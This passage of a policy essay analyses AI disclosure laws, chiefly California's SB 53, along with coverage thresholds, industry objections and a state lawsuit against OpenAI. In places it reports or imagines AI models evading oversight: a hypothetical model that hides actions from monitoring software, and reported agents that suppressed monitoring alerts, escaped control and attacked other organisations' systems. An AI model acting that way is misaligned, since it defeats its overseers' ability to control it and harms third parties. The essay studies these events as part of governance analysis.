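The dilemma is more serious for requirements added to a law later. Independent audits and risk tests that others can repeat would reveal much more than another system card, but few companies provide them today. A legislator who wants to require them has to show that their benefits justify the burden, because they can't argue that the industry already does this.

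### What a legal duty adds

Making disclosure compulsory can be useful even if companies publish the same documents as before. Under Anthropic's proposal, a company that lied about following its framework could face a civil penalty as well as bad publicity, and an employee who knew about the lie could report it as a legal violation. Minimum requirements for the documents' contents would also make them easier to compare, and companies that now publish little would have to publish more.

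This assumes that companies obey the law, which they do not always do. The European Union requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training data. *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Google and xAI had not done so by March 2026. It also assesses five summaries from other developers and finds that four met the law's standard. Swiss AI, which released its model openly, received top marks for its summary, while Microsoft's summary for its Phi model failed.

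If small research teams can write these summaries, the paperwork is unlikely to have stopped the largest companies. Blankvoort and colleagues think developers became secretive about data to gain a competitive advantage and avoid liability. Companies may comply more willingly with a duty to publish safety plans, because training data is unusually sensitive given the many copyright lawsuits over it, and because they decide for themselves what the plans contain. But even a one-page summary can hurt a company if it helps a competitor or a plaintiff, and a company in that position will need a stronger reason to publish than the existence of a legal requirement.

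### A rule that suits its author

A company has a reason to favour rules it already meets, since its competitors would have to spend more to catch up. Anthropic was well placed to benefit from such rules. In 2026 the Future of Life Institute ranked it first for sharing information, well ahead of xAI and Meta.

Anthropic's proposal also omits the subjects on which the company discloses least. Anthropic scored at most 3 of the 34 points that the 2025 transparency index awards for openness about data, computing power and other resources. An innocent explanation is that the proposal deals with catastrophic risks, and much of this information has little to do with them. That is convincing for water consumption but less so for computing power, which the Commerce Department had wanted to track for national security reasons.

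Other details fit the suspicion less well. Anthropic's proposal does not mention constitutions, although Anthropic already published one for its Claude models and requiring the same of everyone would have added no burden for it. Because the proposal exempts smaller companies, the competitors with the most catching up to do would be large enough to afford it. Anthropic would also have exposed itself to penalties for misleading statements, a risk it could otherwise have avoided.

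Anthropic's self-interest is therefore a reason to look closely at what it left out, but it does not make the listed duties bad ones. Ball and Kokotajlo, who did not work for a developer when they wrote their proposal, also wanted companies to publish their safety arguments and protect whistleblowers. They also asked companies to announce major new capabilities early, which would have been new work for every company, including Anthropic.

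A self-interested proposal would do the most damage if legislators treated it as an upper limit on what anyone may require, for example by passing it as a federal law that overrides stricter state rules. Anthropic did not ask for this in its proposal, and described the contents as minimum standards. It went beyond those standards in the new framework and draft bill it published in 2026.

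## Why only the largest developers are covered

Anthropic's proposal would exempt smaller companies, as most disclosure proposals for frontier AI do. The claim that disclosure is a light burden depends heavily on this exemption, since paperwork that Google could easily handle might take up much of a start-up's year. Legislators therefore need a test for who must comply, based on the AI model, how people use it, or the company that built it.

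Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* that regulation should be based on the company. The Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, published the paper in July 2025. Ball wrote it with the legal scholar Ketan Ramakrishnan before joining the White House. They say they may disagree with each other about how strict the rules should be, but they consider some transparency requirement prudent. Their test for which companies to cover would work with anything from simple disclosure to the constant inspections that nuclear plants face.

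### Uses, models or companies

A use-based law applies to anyone who uses AI for a sensitive purpose, such as hiring or lending. Ball and Ramakrishnan's example is HB 1709, a Texas bill that legislators seriously considered until March 2025. It would have required impact assessments for AI that could materially affect a person's access to jobs, loans and other services. On their reading, an employer might have needed one just to advertise a job on social media, because an algorithm decides who sees the advertisement. Such a law burdens a huge number of companies without addressing the dangers that frontier rules are meant for. For example, a model's customers can do little to detect a tendency to deceive people that it acquired in training.

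A model-based law applies to models with a certain property, nearly always the amount of computing power used in training. SB 1047 set its threshold at 10^26 operations, although no research had shown that models become dangerous at that point. Ball and Ramakrishnan think training compute is becoming a worse proxy, though they don't object to rough proxies in general. OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024, got much of its ability from reinforcement learning and from extra computing time while answering. Its smaller version, o1-mini, beat many frontier models at mathematics and coding but almost certainly took fewer than 10^26 operations to train.

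The operations are also hard to count. A developer may use one model to generate training data for another, or restart a failed training run from an earlier point, and a law would have to specify whether that work counts. If a model keeps learning after release, its everyday use might count as training too. Two states could answer these questions differently and so disagree about whether a model is covered.

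There are still good arguments for compute thresholds. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) calls training compute the most suitable measure currently available for identifying models that deserve further scrutiny. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* argues that a threshold is only a first filter, and that without one, regulators would have to test every new model for dangerous abilities, which would hurt start-ups far more than a threshold would. It adds that many alternatives, such as the number of users, can be measured only after release, when it may be too late.

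Ball and Ramakrishnan's test largely avoids that last problem. Their sample clause covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on advanced general-purpose AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one, so a company would know whether it was covered before it trained anything. Spending has its own accounting problems. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) found only two existing sets of open guidelines for counting cost or compute. But disputes over which salaries to include matter only for companies near the $1 billion threshold, and the largest developers spend well above it.

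A company-based law can also deal with dangers that do not come from any one model. A developer might guard a valuable algorithm badly, or fail to notice an employee sabotaging its safety systems. Ball and Ramakrishnan compare AI developers to banks, whose products can suddenly become risky because of something the bank does elsewhere. Drugs, by contrast, rarely become more dangerous after they leave the factory, so it makes sense to regulate each drug separately.

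The choice also affects how disclosure works. If a duty begins when a company releases a "new" model, lawyers must decide how much a company can alter an old model before it counts as new. Ball and Ramakrishnan would instead have a covered company report at regular intervals on major new capabilities in any model it is training, storing or deploying. These reports would cover models used only inside the company, which system cards published at release can miss.

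### What the exemption saves

Ball and Ramakrishnan estimate that five to ten American companies build frontier systems. Extending the requirements to smaller companies could take a much larger share of their budgets. Suppose compliance cost every covered company $2 million a year for lawyers, documentation and staff. That would be 0.2 percent of a $1 billion research budget but 20 percent of a $10 million one, which could be the salaries of several researchers.

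In practice, compliance costs rise somewhat with company size, because a larger company has more models and staff to cover. But even if the large company paid five times as much, its $10 million bill would be 1 percent of its research spending.

The exemption also limits the total cost. At the original price, ten large companies would pay a total of $20 million a year. Adding 500 small ones would cost another $1 billion a year, mostly for reports on models that reveal little about the frontier. Officials would also have to read those reports, and Ball and Ramakrishnan think the government has too few technical staff to cover so many.

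These savings matter more if legislators later expand the duties. In November 2026, a panel that Governor Newsom convened recommended independent audits and a 48-hour deadline for incident reports, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (2026).

### Where the laws draw the line

No law in force uses Ball and Ramakrishnan's test alone. California's SB 53 combines a model threshold with a company threshold. Anyone who trains a model with more than 10^26 operations is a frontier developer with fairly light duties, according to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). Stricter duties apply if the developer and its affiliates also had more than $500 million of revenue in the previous calendar year. Legislators raised that figure from $100 million to address opponents' concerns, according to the state's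 Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee (2025).

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a House of Representatives bill, adds a spending test. It counts developers as "large" if they have trained a model using more than 10^26 operations and, over 36 months, had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. That spending averages about $333 million a year, a third of Ball and Ramakrishnan's figure. A higher tier starts at $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending over the same period.

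| Threshold | Source | Catches | Misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than 10^26 operations | SB 53, lighter duties | Anyone who trains a very large model, including a well-funded start-up | Capable models trained with less compute, even at a giant company |
| The same, plus over $500 million of revenue in a year | SB 53, stricter duties | Established developers with large sales | Rich laboratories with little to sell |
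| Over $1 billion of AI research spending in a year | Ball and Ramakrishnan | Heavy spenders, with or without a product | Developers that reach the frontier cheaply |
| More than 10^26 operations, over $50 million of revenue and at least $1 billion of AI spending in 36 months | FRONTIER Act, "large" tier | Heavy spenders with modest sales | Laboratories with almost no sales, and cheap models |

The revenue tests would not cover a laboratory that raised billions of dollars from investors, trained a very powerful model and used it only for its own research. Because it sold nothing, it would fall outside California's stricter tier and the FRONTIER Act's large tier, even though outsiders would know less about it than about almost any other developer. A spending test would cover it.

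The European Union's threshold is much lower, at 10^25 operations. Maldonado explains in *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* that crossing it creates only a presumption of serious risk, which a developer can rebut by showing that its model is less capable than the most advanced ones. This makes the lower threshold less harsh, but a small developer would still have to pay someone to make the argument.

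### The small-company objection

Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) is a venture capital firm that invests in AI start-ups, which it calls "Little Tech". Its head of AI policy, Matt Perault, argues that disclosure duties burden these companies most. He warns in *AI Model Facts* that making sure disclosures contain no errors can be extremely expensive, because a law may punish inaccurate or incomplete ones. A start-up may not have a lawyer, and different states may require different disclosures. His colleague Guido Appenzeller, who sits on start-ups' boards, describes companies of seven people, most with doctorates in computer science and none with a background in law.

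The 20 percent burden in the invented example would be serious, which supports the objection to covering small companies, but the frontier laws mostly don't cover them. In May 2025, a16z itself recommended revenue thresholds as a way to exempt them. *To Help AI Startups Compete, Use Revenue-based Thresholds* (Appenzeller and Perault, 2025) argued that a company with high revenue can afford a legal team, whereas one with high training costs may just have generous investors. California included a revenue threshold in SB 53 four months later.

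The firm was still dissatisfied. In a16z's *What Counts as an AI Startup?*, Appenzeller and Perault point to a company with few employees that reached an annual rate of $500 million in revenue after about 15 months, and complain that California would put it in the same category as Google. But the company would be covered only if it also trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, and $2 million is 0.4 percent of $500 million.

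Appenzeller and Perault mentioned a Texas proposal's $100 billion threshold as one that would still separate start-ups from larger companies. In 2025, that threshold would have exempted both OpenAI and Anthropic, whose disclosures are among the most useful.

The deeper disagreement is about small companies at the frontier. Perault wants start-ups to compete there, and Appenzeller says that a few doctoral students can sometimes raise more than $100 million, enough to train a model that some people would call frontier. A threshold that covers everyone at the frontier can never satisfy them. But for someone worried about catastrophe, a dangerous model is no safer when a small team builds it. California's lighter tier is a reasonable compromise because it would require these companies to report serious incidents but not to publish a full safety framework.

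Perault's alternative is a short fact sheet for each new base model, listing its release date, the date its training data ends, the languages it supports, the developer's headquarters and a link to the terms of service. It might also include scores on well-established benchmarks. He would not require start-ups that adapt someone else's model to provide the same information. The sheet would take little work to write and would help customers choose a product, but it would leave out risk tests, safeguards and incidents. It does badly on the use test because a government choosing between licensing and liability would learn almost nothing from it.

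California already requires something similar from its smaller frontier developers, who must publish a model's release date, supported languages, intended uses and general restrictions. On this part of the law, at least, a16z's position is close to California's.

Perault also argues that many disclosure duties violate the First Amendment, which limits the government's power to compel speech. He cites two cases in which a federal appeals court ruled against California laws, one on assessing online risks to children and the other on reporting content moderation policies. A safety framework contains a company's own opinions about future dangers, so a court might object to requiring one on similar grounds. A report that a model escaped its test environment on a certain day is much closer to the "purely factual" disclosure that courts more readily accept. The First Amendment argument applies to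 large companies too, so exempting start-ups would not answer it.

As an investor, a16z profits if start-ups avoid costs, and it has little reason to discuss what the public would lose. That is a reason to discount its choice of threshold, but its point about fixed costs would hold no matter who made it.

### DeepSeek and cheap models

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model that anyone could download and that used much the same approach as o1. According to Maldonado, the first model to pass 10^26 operations was Grok 3, which came out in February. A compute threshold at that level would therefore not have covered R1.

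DeepSeek also made smaller models by distillation, which trains one model on the output of a more capable one. In one case it generated about a million worked answers and used them to train a version of Meta's open Llama model. Appenzeller and Perault estimate that the final training run cost under $1,000, while all the Meta and DeepSeek research behind the result cost closer to $1 billion. These are rough estimates from critics of cost thresholds, but they illustrate why a threshold on the cost of one model is hard to apply, since the cost could vary by a factor of a million depending on what the law counts.

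A company-based test covers models that are cheap to train when a large company makes them. OpenAI's total spending would bring o1-mini within the law, however little the model cost to train. The test fails when a company spends little overall and builds on other people's work. Ball and Ramakrishnan acknowledge this gap, but argue that the most advanced developers create distinctive risks and need their own rules.

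Disclosure by the largest developers can also give some warning about their imitators. With a full report on o1 in September 2024, officials would have known roughly what to expect from a model like R1. They would have had only about four months to prepare, which is enough time to brief ministers but hardly enough to pass a law.

Ball and Ramakrishnan are less worried about evasion. A developer could split its research among several companies to keep each below $1 billion, but banking and labour law already have ways to treat related companies as one. They also expect such a split to be obvious because there are so few developers at the frontier.

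### Developers abroad and open weights

American laws, as written, can cover DeepSeek. California's definition applies to any "person" who trains a large enough model, and the FRONTIER Act would reach entities in "interstate or foreign commerce". But collecting a fine from a company with no American staff or assets is much harder. Appenzeller adds that anyone who can't get a model in the United States because of American rules can download one from abroad, because "bad guys don't tend to follow rules".

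His point is stronger against a ban than against a disclosure duty. A duty to publish test results does not stop an American company from offering its model, so it gives users little reason to switch to a foreign one. Information about American developers is also useful without matching reports from China, though officials would have limited information about Chinese developers if those companies published nothing.

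When a developer discloses little, researchers can still download and test its model themselves if the weights are open. But they can't see how the developer uses its unreleased models, or what went wrong during training. And once thousands of people run their own copies, the developer itself may not hear about incidents.

### Thresholds that age

A fixed compute threshold covers more companies as computing gets cheaper. Appenzeller calls any number written into law "a time bomb" because leading AI chips have become about a thousand times faster in ten years. Maldonado cites a projection by Epoch AI, a research group, that roughly 30 notable models will exceed 10^26 operations by 2027 and more than 200 will by 2030. One company can train many models, so this does not mean 200 companies, but the number of developers would probably grow too.

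A revenue or spending condition slows the spread of the rules to smaller developers. A start-up that trains a model with more than 10^26 operations in 2030 will not face California's stricter duties until its revenue reaches $500 million. Ball and Ramakrishnan expect thresholds based on the company to need fewer changes than thresholds based on the model, and they think ordinary legislators can follow company budgets more easily than training methods.

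The thresholds still have to be revised over time. SB 53 requires the California Department of Technology to recommend changes to the definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027, but only the legislature can adopt them. The European Commission can amend its threshold itself. Under the FRONTIER Act, a Commerce Department official could raise the thresholds but never lower them. This would protect start-ups from a gradual expansion of the law's coverage, but the official could not extend coverage to smaller models if they became dangerous.

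Maldonado would replace fixed numbers with a definition of dangerous capabilities that a federal centre updates regularly. This is attractive because it targets what people fear. But Ball and Ramakrishnan warn that companies would have a reason not to look for dangerous capabilities if finding one brought them under the law. A dollar threshold does not create that incentive.

### If capable models became cheap to train

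The case for covering only the largest developers depends on dangerous abilities remaining expensive to develop. This may change, and California's legislators wrote in SB 53 that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose catastrophic risks and that "additional legislation may be needed at that time".

Lowering the thresholds alone would bring back the 20 percent burden, so legislators would also have to reduce the duties. Incident reports suit small companies best, since a company with no incidents has almost nothing to write. Whistleblower protection also adds little burden. A full safety framework is harder to justify, because a ten-person company would probably copy someone else's. Even light duties would require more officials to receive the reports, and some developers would be individuals whom no agency could find.

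Ball and Ramakrishnan think a separate company-based law might work if a manageable number of smaller companies held the dangerous models. They doubt this would last, and admit they have no "very good answer" if the models spread further. Strict limits on who may possess or use a model would threaten personal liberty and might fail without cooperation between countries. Ball and Ramakrishnan are more confident about spending heavily to protect critical infrastructure, which would help even if nobody knew who had the models.

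## California's SB 53 and its first year

On 29 September 2025, a year after vetoing SB 1047, Governor Gavin Newsom signed the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), the first American law on frontier AI. It took effect on 1 January 2026. *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law* (Singer and Phillips-Robins, 2025) calls it "a blueprint for evidence-generating transparency measures". The law's first year offers early evidence of whether such measures are as cheap and useful as their supporters expect.

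### The California Report

When Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he asked Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Tour Chayes of Berkeley, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, then president of the Carnegie Endowment, to help the state decide how to govern AI. Their working group published *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) in June 2025. The report took no position on any particular bill. It offered eight principles for legislators and described the general approach as "trust but verify".

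The "trust" part means drawing on the companies' expertise, since they know far more about their models than any official does. Bommasani and colleagues concluded from the history of consumer products and the energy industry that a government can rely on an industry's knowledge if someone independent can check its safety claims. They proposed whistleblower protection, third-party evaluations and public disclosure as the main ways to make AI more transparent. They also wanted a system for reporting harm after release, because even a perfectly designed policy would miss some of it. Existing agencies could often act on those reports without new powers specific to AI.

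Newsom had asked for rules based on evidence, and the working group interpreted "evidence" broadly. Because the science of testing AI is immature, Bommasani and colleagues counted simulations, adversarial tests and historical comparisons as well as harm that has already happened. If only past harm counted, a state could not act against a new kind of catastrophe until one had happened. They recommended policies that generate more evidence, so that later legislators can make better decisions.

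This is close to Winter and Bullock's argument, but the two groups draw different lessons from the early internet. Winter and Bullock think it benefited from governments mostly leaving it alone. Bommasani and colleagues emphasise that early decisions about its design and governance lasted a long time, which makes them less comfortable with waiting. If early choices do persist, that is also a reason to start with rules that are easy to revise.

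Some critics saw the report as a form of delay. In *California Governor's Report Sidesteps AI Liability*, Stein and Harris (2025) complained that it did not substantively discuss making companies pay for the harm they cause. Because the report came out more than halfway through the legislative year, they expected serious work on liability to wait until at least 2026. They compared Newsom's decision to commission a report with the tactics of the tobacco and fossil fuel industries. That comparison seems too harsh, since California passed a law about three months after the report came out, though not the liability law Stein and Harris wanted.

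### What developers must disclose

The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection presented SB 53 as a way to carry out the report's recommendations and called its approach "very light-touch". The state Senate had approved the bill by 37 votes to none.

According to the statute's text in AGORA, the 10^26 threshold counts the original training run and any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning by the developer. The $500 million revenue threshold includes affiliates' revenue, so a company cannot avoid the stricter duties by moving its sales to a subsidiary.

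| Duty | Who must comply | Who receives the information | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Large developers | The public | Review every year; publish material changes within 30 days |
| Model report | All frontier developers, with more detail from large ones | The public | No later than release |
| Summary of risks from internal use | Large developers | Office of Emergency Services | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer sets |
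| Critical safety incident | All frontier developers | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days after discovery |
| Incident with an imminent risk of death or serious injury | All frontier developers | An appropriate authority, such as the police | 24 hours after discovery |

A large developer's safety framework must explain how the company sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities, which safeguards it applies, and how it reviews them before it releases a model or uses one extensively in-house. It must also explain how the company secures unreleased weights, responds to incidents, uses outside evaluators and relevant standards, updates the framework, and makes sure staff follow it. Finally, it must address risks from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight.

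The model report from a smaller frontier developer contains little more than the fact sheet that Perault would accept. A large developer must also summarize its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, and how much outside evaluators were involved. It can include all of this in an ordinary system card. Because the law requires only summaries, a reader may learn that a model passed a test without learning enough to repeat the test.

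Developers may redact information when necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. They must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as they safely can. They must also keep the full text for five years, so it should still exist if the attorney general later sues. The public has to rely on the company's explanation until then.

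### Catastrophic risks and reportable incidents

SB 53 covers only very large dangers. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of three things:

- give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
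- commit a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- evade the control of its developer or user.

The definition would cover a $2 billion fraud committed by an AI agent acting alone, but not a hundred unrelated frauds of $20 million each, even though the total loss would be the same. It also excludes a fall in a company's share price, lawful federal government activity, and information that people could easily find elsewhere. It covers autonomous cyberattacks, which SB 1047 also addressed, but not attacks in which a human hacker closely directs the model.

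SB 53 defines critical safety incidents narrowly. Unauthorised access to a model's weights or loss of control of a model counts only if it results in death or bodily injury. If spies copied the weights of a company's best model and nobody was hurt, the company would not have to report the theft under this provision. Harm from a catastrophic risk also counts, but the authorities would presumably already know that something had happened.

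The remaining category covers some near misses. A developer must report when a model deceives it to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and shows a "materially increased catastrophic risk". Wei and Heim's definition of an incident would include many more events that could have caused harm.

Members of the public can report incidents too. The Office of Emergency Services must review the developers' reports and may pass them to the legislature, the governor or federal officials, but the reports are exempt from California's public records law. From January 2027, the office must send the legislature and governor an annual summary that combines the reports and leaves out the companies' names. Other researchers may learn how many incidents occurred but not enough to work out what caused them.

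### One developer's year

Suppose a company called Larkspur had $2 billion of revenue last year and has trained a model with 3 × 10^26 operations. In January it publishes its safety framework, in which it promises extra safeguards for any model that would greatly help a novice make a biological weapon and lists the tests it will use to identify such models.

Larkspur releases a new model in March and publishes a system card the same day. In the card, it summarises the biological test results and discloses that an outside firm ran two of the tests. Larkspur redacts a dangerous laboratory procedure and explains the redaction in a sentence. At the end of the month, it sends the Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of its assessment of risks from internal use, and it will send another every three months.

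In May, the managers decide that one of the tests takes too long and remove it from the framework. Larkspur has 30 days to publish the new text and a justification. Officials and researchers may find the justification weak, but SB 53 gives nobody the power to reject it.

On 3 July, engineers at Larkspur discover that a model writing training code has hidden some of its actions from the company's monitoring software. Larkspur has to judge whether this shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. If it does, the company must report the incident by 18 July. If Larkspur decides that it doesn't, the office may never hear about the event or the decision.

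In September, a safety researcher finds that Larkspur skipped one of the promised tests before the March release. She reports this through the anonymous internal channel that the law requires. The company must update her every month on its investigation and tell its officers and directors about the complaint within the quarter. She can also go to the attorney general, and Larkspur may not punish her for it.

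The attorney general, and nobody else, could sue Larkspur for a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on its severity. The maximum penalty for one violation would be 0.05 percent of Larkspur's annual revenue, so the bad publicity might worry its managers more. The penalty applies only to large developers, so a smaller frontier developer that failed to report an incident would break the law but face no fine under SB 53 itself.

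By December, Larkspur has produced seven routine documents: the framework, its revision, a model report and four internal-use summaries. Writing them should take Larkspur little time if it already runs the tests, but it also has to build the reporting channels and interpret the law. Mondaq's *How GCs Can Get Ahead*, a guide for chief lawyers, tells them to identify protected employees, work out which uses count as deployment, and decide when the company has "discovered" an incident, a term SB 53 does not define. Charnock and colleagues suggest that developers could save work by turning their confidential summaries into public disclosures, but leave a proper analysis of the costs to later research.

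### What the company decides

The most important decision SB 53 leaves to the company is how much risk to accept. Larkspur must describe its thresholds, but the state does not set them. If Larkspur concluded that its model had a 1-in-1,000 chance of causing a catastrophe and thought the benefits justified the risk, SB 53 would not forbid the release. SB 1047 might have, because it would have banned releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk.

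Larkspur also chooses its tests, its safeguards, and how often it uses outside evaluators. A rival could find the same dangerous ability in its own model, keep the model private, and comply just as fully. Legislators could therefore pass SB 53 without agreeing on how likely a catastrophe is, how to measure the danger, or whether AI research should slow down. That makes it a good example of a law that passes the neutrality test. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an "emerging consensus" around this kind of law, even though the federal government has opposed state regulation of frontier AI.

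The threat of a fine appears to have made companies more careful about what they promise. According to the news site TensorFeed (2026), Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework in December 2025 and described its older Responsible Scaling Policy as voluntary. OpenAI published a Frontier Governance Framework in May 2026 alongside its existing Preparedness Framework. A company with two documents can put its ambitious goals in the voluntary one and promise less in the legally binding one.

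Keeping a "voluntary" safety policy separate from the SB 53 framework may not protect companies as well as they hope. SB 53 defines a framework by its contents, as a set of documented protocols for managing catastrophic risk, and a court might decide that the voluntary policy fits that definition. The separate documents also let readers see which promises a company is willing to defend in court.

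### The first alleged violation and the first lawsuit

The Future of Life Institute found that five leading developers had published fuller frameworks as legal deadlines in the United States and Europe approached. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) explains why outsiders should compare these frameworks. Companies can learn from an assessment exactly which criteria they missed, and regulators can learn where the law has gaps. When one company has a strong practice, it is also harder for the others to call that practice impossible.

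In February 2026, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 when it released its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework called for special safeguards on models with high cybersecurity risk, to prevent them from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding their abilities. The group said the model had reached the high-risk level but OpenAI did not seem to have put those safeguards in place, as Fortune (2026) reported.

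OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework. It said a model needed the extra safeguards only if it combined high cyber risk with the ability to act autonomously over long periods. The company admitted its wording was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified it in the safety report it released with the model.

The Midas Project could make a specific accusation because OpenAI had published its promises, but OpenAI could defend itself by pointing out that its own wording was unclear. SB 53 excuses a false statement if the company made it reasonably and in good faith, but has no such exception for failing to follow a framework. A court would therefore have to decide what the framework required, and might also have to decide whether OpenAI's clarification was a change that needed a published justification.

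The state was slower to prepare than the companies. The law had already taken effect when Mondaq published its guide, but the Office of Emergency Services had not yet released its official reporting system and gave developers contact details to use in the meantime. This is a small failing, but an office without a finished reporting system is probably some way from having the expert staff that Winter and Bullock hoped reporting would create.

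The largest legal action so far relies on laws other than SB 53. In September 2026, Attorney General Rob Bonta announced an investigation of the Hugging Face incident, and his office then subpoenaed OpenAI. The California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026) says the department was also monitoring whether the wider AI industry complied with California law. On 16 November, Bonta sued OpenAI. CNA's *California sues OpenAI over AI models’ cyberattacks on Hugging Face, other companies* called this the first state lawsuit over the attacks.

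IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) describes two claims, unfair competition and public nuisance. The state alleges that OpenAI misled the public about the safety of its testing and let its agents break into other organisations' systems. It wants court orders to change OpenAI's conduct and $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. The state would need to prove 400 violations to collect $1 million from one defendant, the most SB 53 allows for a single serious violation. But the older laws behind these claims let Bonta challenge the conduct itself, while SB 53 mainly covers missing reports, false statements and broken promises.

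OpenAI's spokesman told the Associated Press that the suit singled out one company for a problem that every major AI lab had identified. He said OpenAI had published detailed technical and independent reports and would keep sharing information with the attorney general. No court has yet ruled on the claims.

The lawsuit offers some evidence on the use test. Bonta drew on OpenAI's disclosures, including a report in October that agents working inside the company could suppress monitoring alerts. The same facts could help a legislator write a safety standard or a court decide whether a company had been careless. But a company that sees its disclosures used in a lawsuit will be tempted to volunteer less, which makes a legal duty to disclose more valuable.

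Bonta nevertheless had to investigate to learn much of what he knows. According to the complaint, OpenAI told his office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports that his office still did not know the full extent of the problem, because OpenAI had not answered all of the office's detailed questions. Since incident reports are confidential, outsiders cannot tell how many of those events OpenAI reported under SB 53, or whether it had to report any of them.

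### Carnegie's report on implementation

A week before the lawsuit, the Carnegie Endowment published *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a long guide to putting SB 53 into practice. The guide describes an "evidence dilemma" in which governments may entrench ineffective policies if they act too early, but may leave people exposed to serious risks if they wait. It presents SB 53 as a partial way out, because the law produces evidence for later policies while leaving companies free to manage risks as they see fit.

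They argue that the details California settles now will shape how it manages AI risks for years. Officials must decide which companies to cover, how detailed a framework should be, and which incident reports deserve urgent attention. These choices affect the law's cost and usefulness. A one-page framework would cost little to produce but be nearly worthless. If officials asked for reports of every minor malfunction, they might miss the few serious warnings among hundreds of trivial ones.

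Singer and colleagues call the law "a critical first step" but do not think it is enough. They want California to build up the organisations that test and assess models, ensure companies report enough information about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that fully automates AI research. They also expect the state's experience to be useful elsewhere. For example, a government that wants proof of safety testing before release will face many of the same questions about what counts as adequate evidence.

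They slightly overstate the "verify" half of the approach when they write that it empowers government bodies to check the industry's claims. The Office of Emergency Services can review incident reports, and the attorney general can investigate a suspected violation, as Bonta did. But SB 53 does not authorise either of them to inspect models routinely or repeat a company's tests. The California Report had recommended legal protection for outside researchers who evaluate models, but SB 53 contains none.

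People who worked on the guide had close ties to the law, and some have since joined organizations it affects. Singer was a lead writer of the California Report, and Cuéllar, who co-led that report and contributed to the guide, now works for Anthropic. Dean Ball, who advised on the guide, works for OpenAI, and Michael Chen, another contributor, has joined the Office of Emergency Services. Cuéllar, Ball and Chen all finished their work on the guide before they moved.

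These connections are a reason to read the paper's praise of SB 53 cautiously, since some contributors were judging a law based on their own advice. They are less of a concern for its criticisms, because the proposed improvements would increase scrutiny of the companies that now employ Cuéllar and Ball. Chen's move may help the law work, since the office must interpret technical reports and needs people who have thought about how to read them, though the move also shows how few such people there are.

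### What legislators removed

*California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reported that legislators had weakened SB 53 after lobbying by the technology industry. *California's SB 53* (Future of Privacy Forum, 2025) explains that early drafts would have let the attorney general update the law's main definitions directly, but the final text leaves that power to the legislature. This makes the definitions slower to adapt, though it also addresses companies' fear that an official might suddenly extend the law to them.

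The final law also dropped independent audits. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) argues that without them, enforcement must rely on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. It quotes Newsom as saying the law "does a little, not enough". Charnock and colleagues are less worried about dishonesty. They acknowledge that a company could understate a risk that nobody else can check, but think it has little incentive to, because its published framework leaves a record that might later expose it.

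That reply works best for lies that eventually have visible consequences. If Larkspur claimed to have run a test it had skipped, a researcher who noticed could expose the lie. But if it ran a poor test and honestly reported a reassuring result, there would be no lie to expose. An independent auditor might recognise that the test was poor, although auditors would need better standards than they have today.

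Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 1047 and SB 53, predicted in February 2026 that audits could return under California's next governor. Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026) also quotes him saying the companies' opposition showed the law was "actually doing something". By November, Newsom had signed one law creating a framework for independent organisations to assess AI models and another creating a state registry of AI auditors. He was also proposing compulsory independent testing, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026).

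SB 53 does not seem to have ended the debate in California, despite the fear that a disclosure law would satisfy legislators and delay anything stronger. Within a year of it taking effect, the governor who vetoed SB 1047 was asking for substantive rules. The summer's incidents probably changed his mind more than any report filed under the law did, so the outcome might have been different in a quieter year.

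Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026) also faults the law for lacking, among other things, a dedicated regulator, a required shutdown mechanism and any rules on training data. The highest rating it gives the law is "partial", for transparency. Some of these gaps are deliberate, because a required shutdown mechanism would be a substantive rule rather than a disclosure requirement. The lack of a regulator is more serious, because even a pure disclosure law needs someone to read and compare the documents.

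### Who counts as a whistleblower

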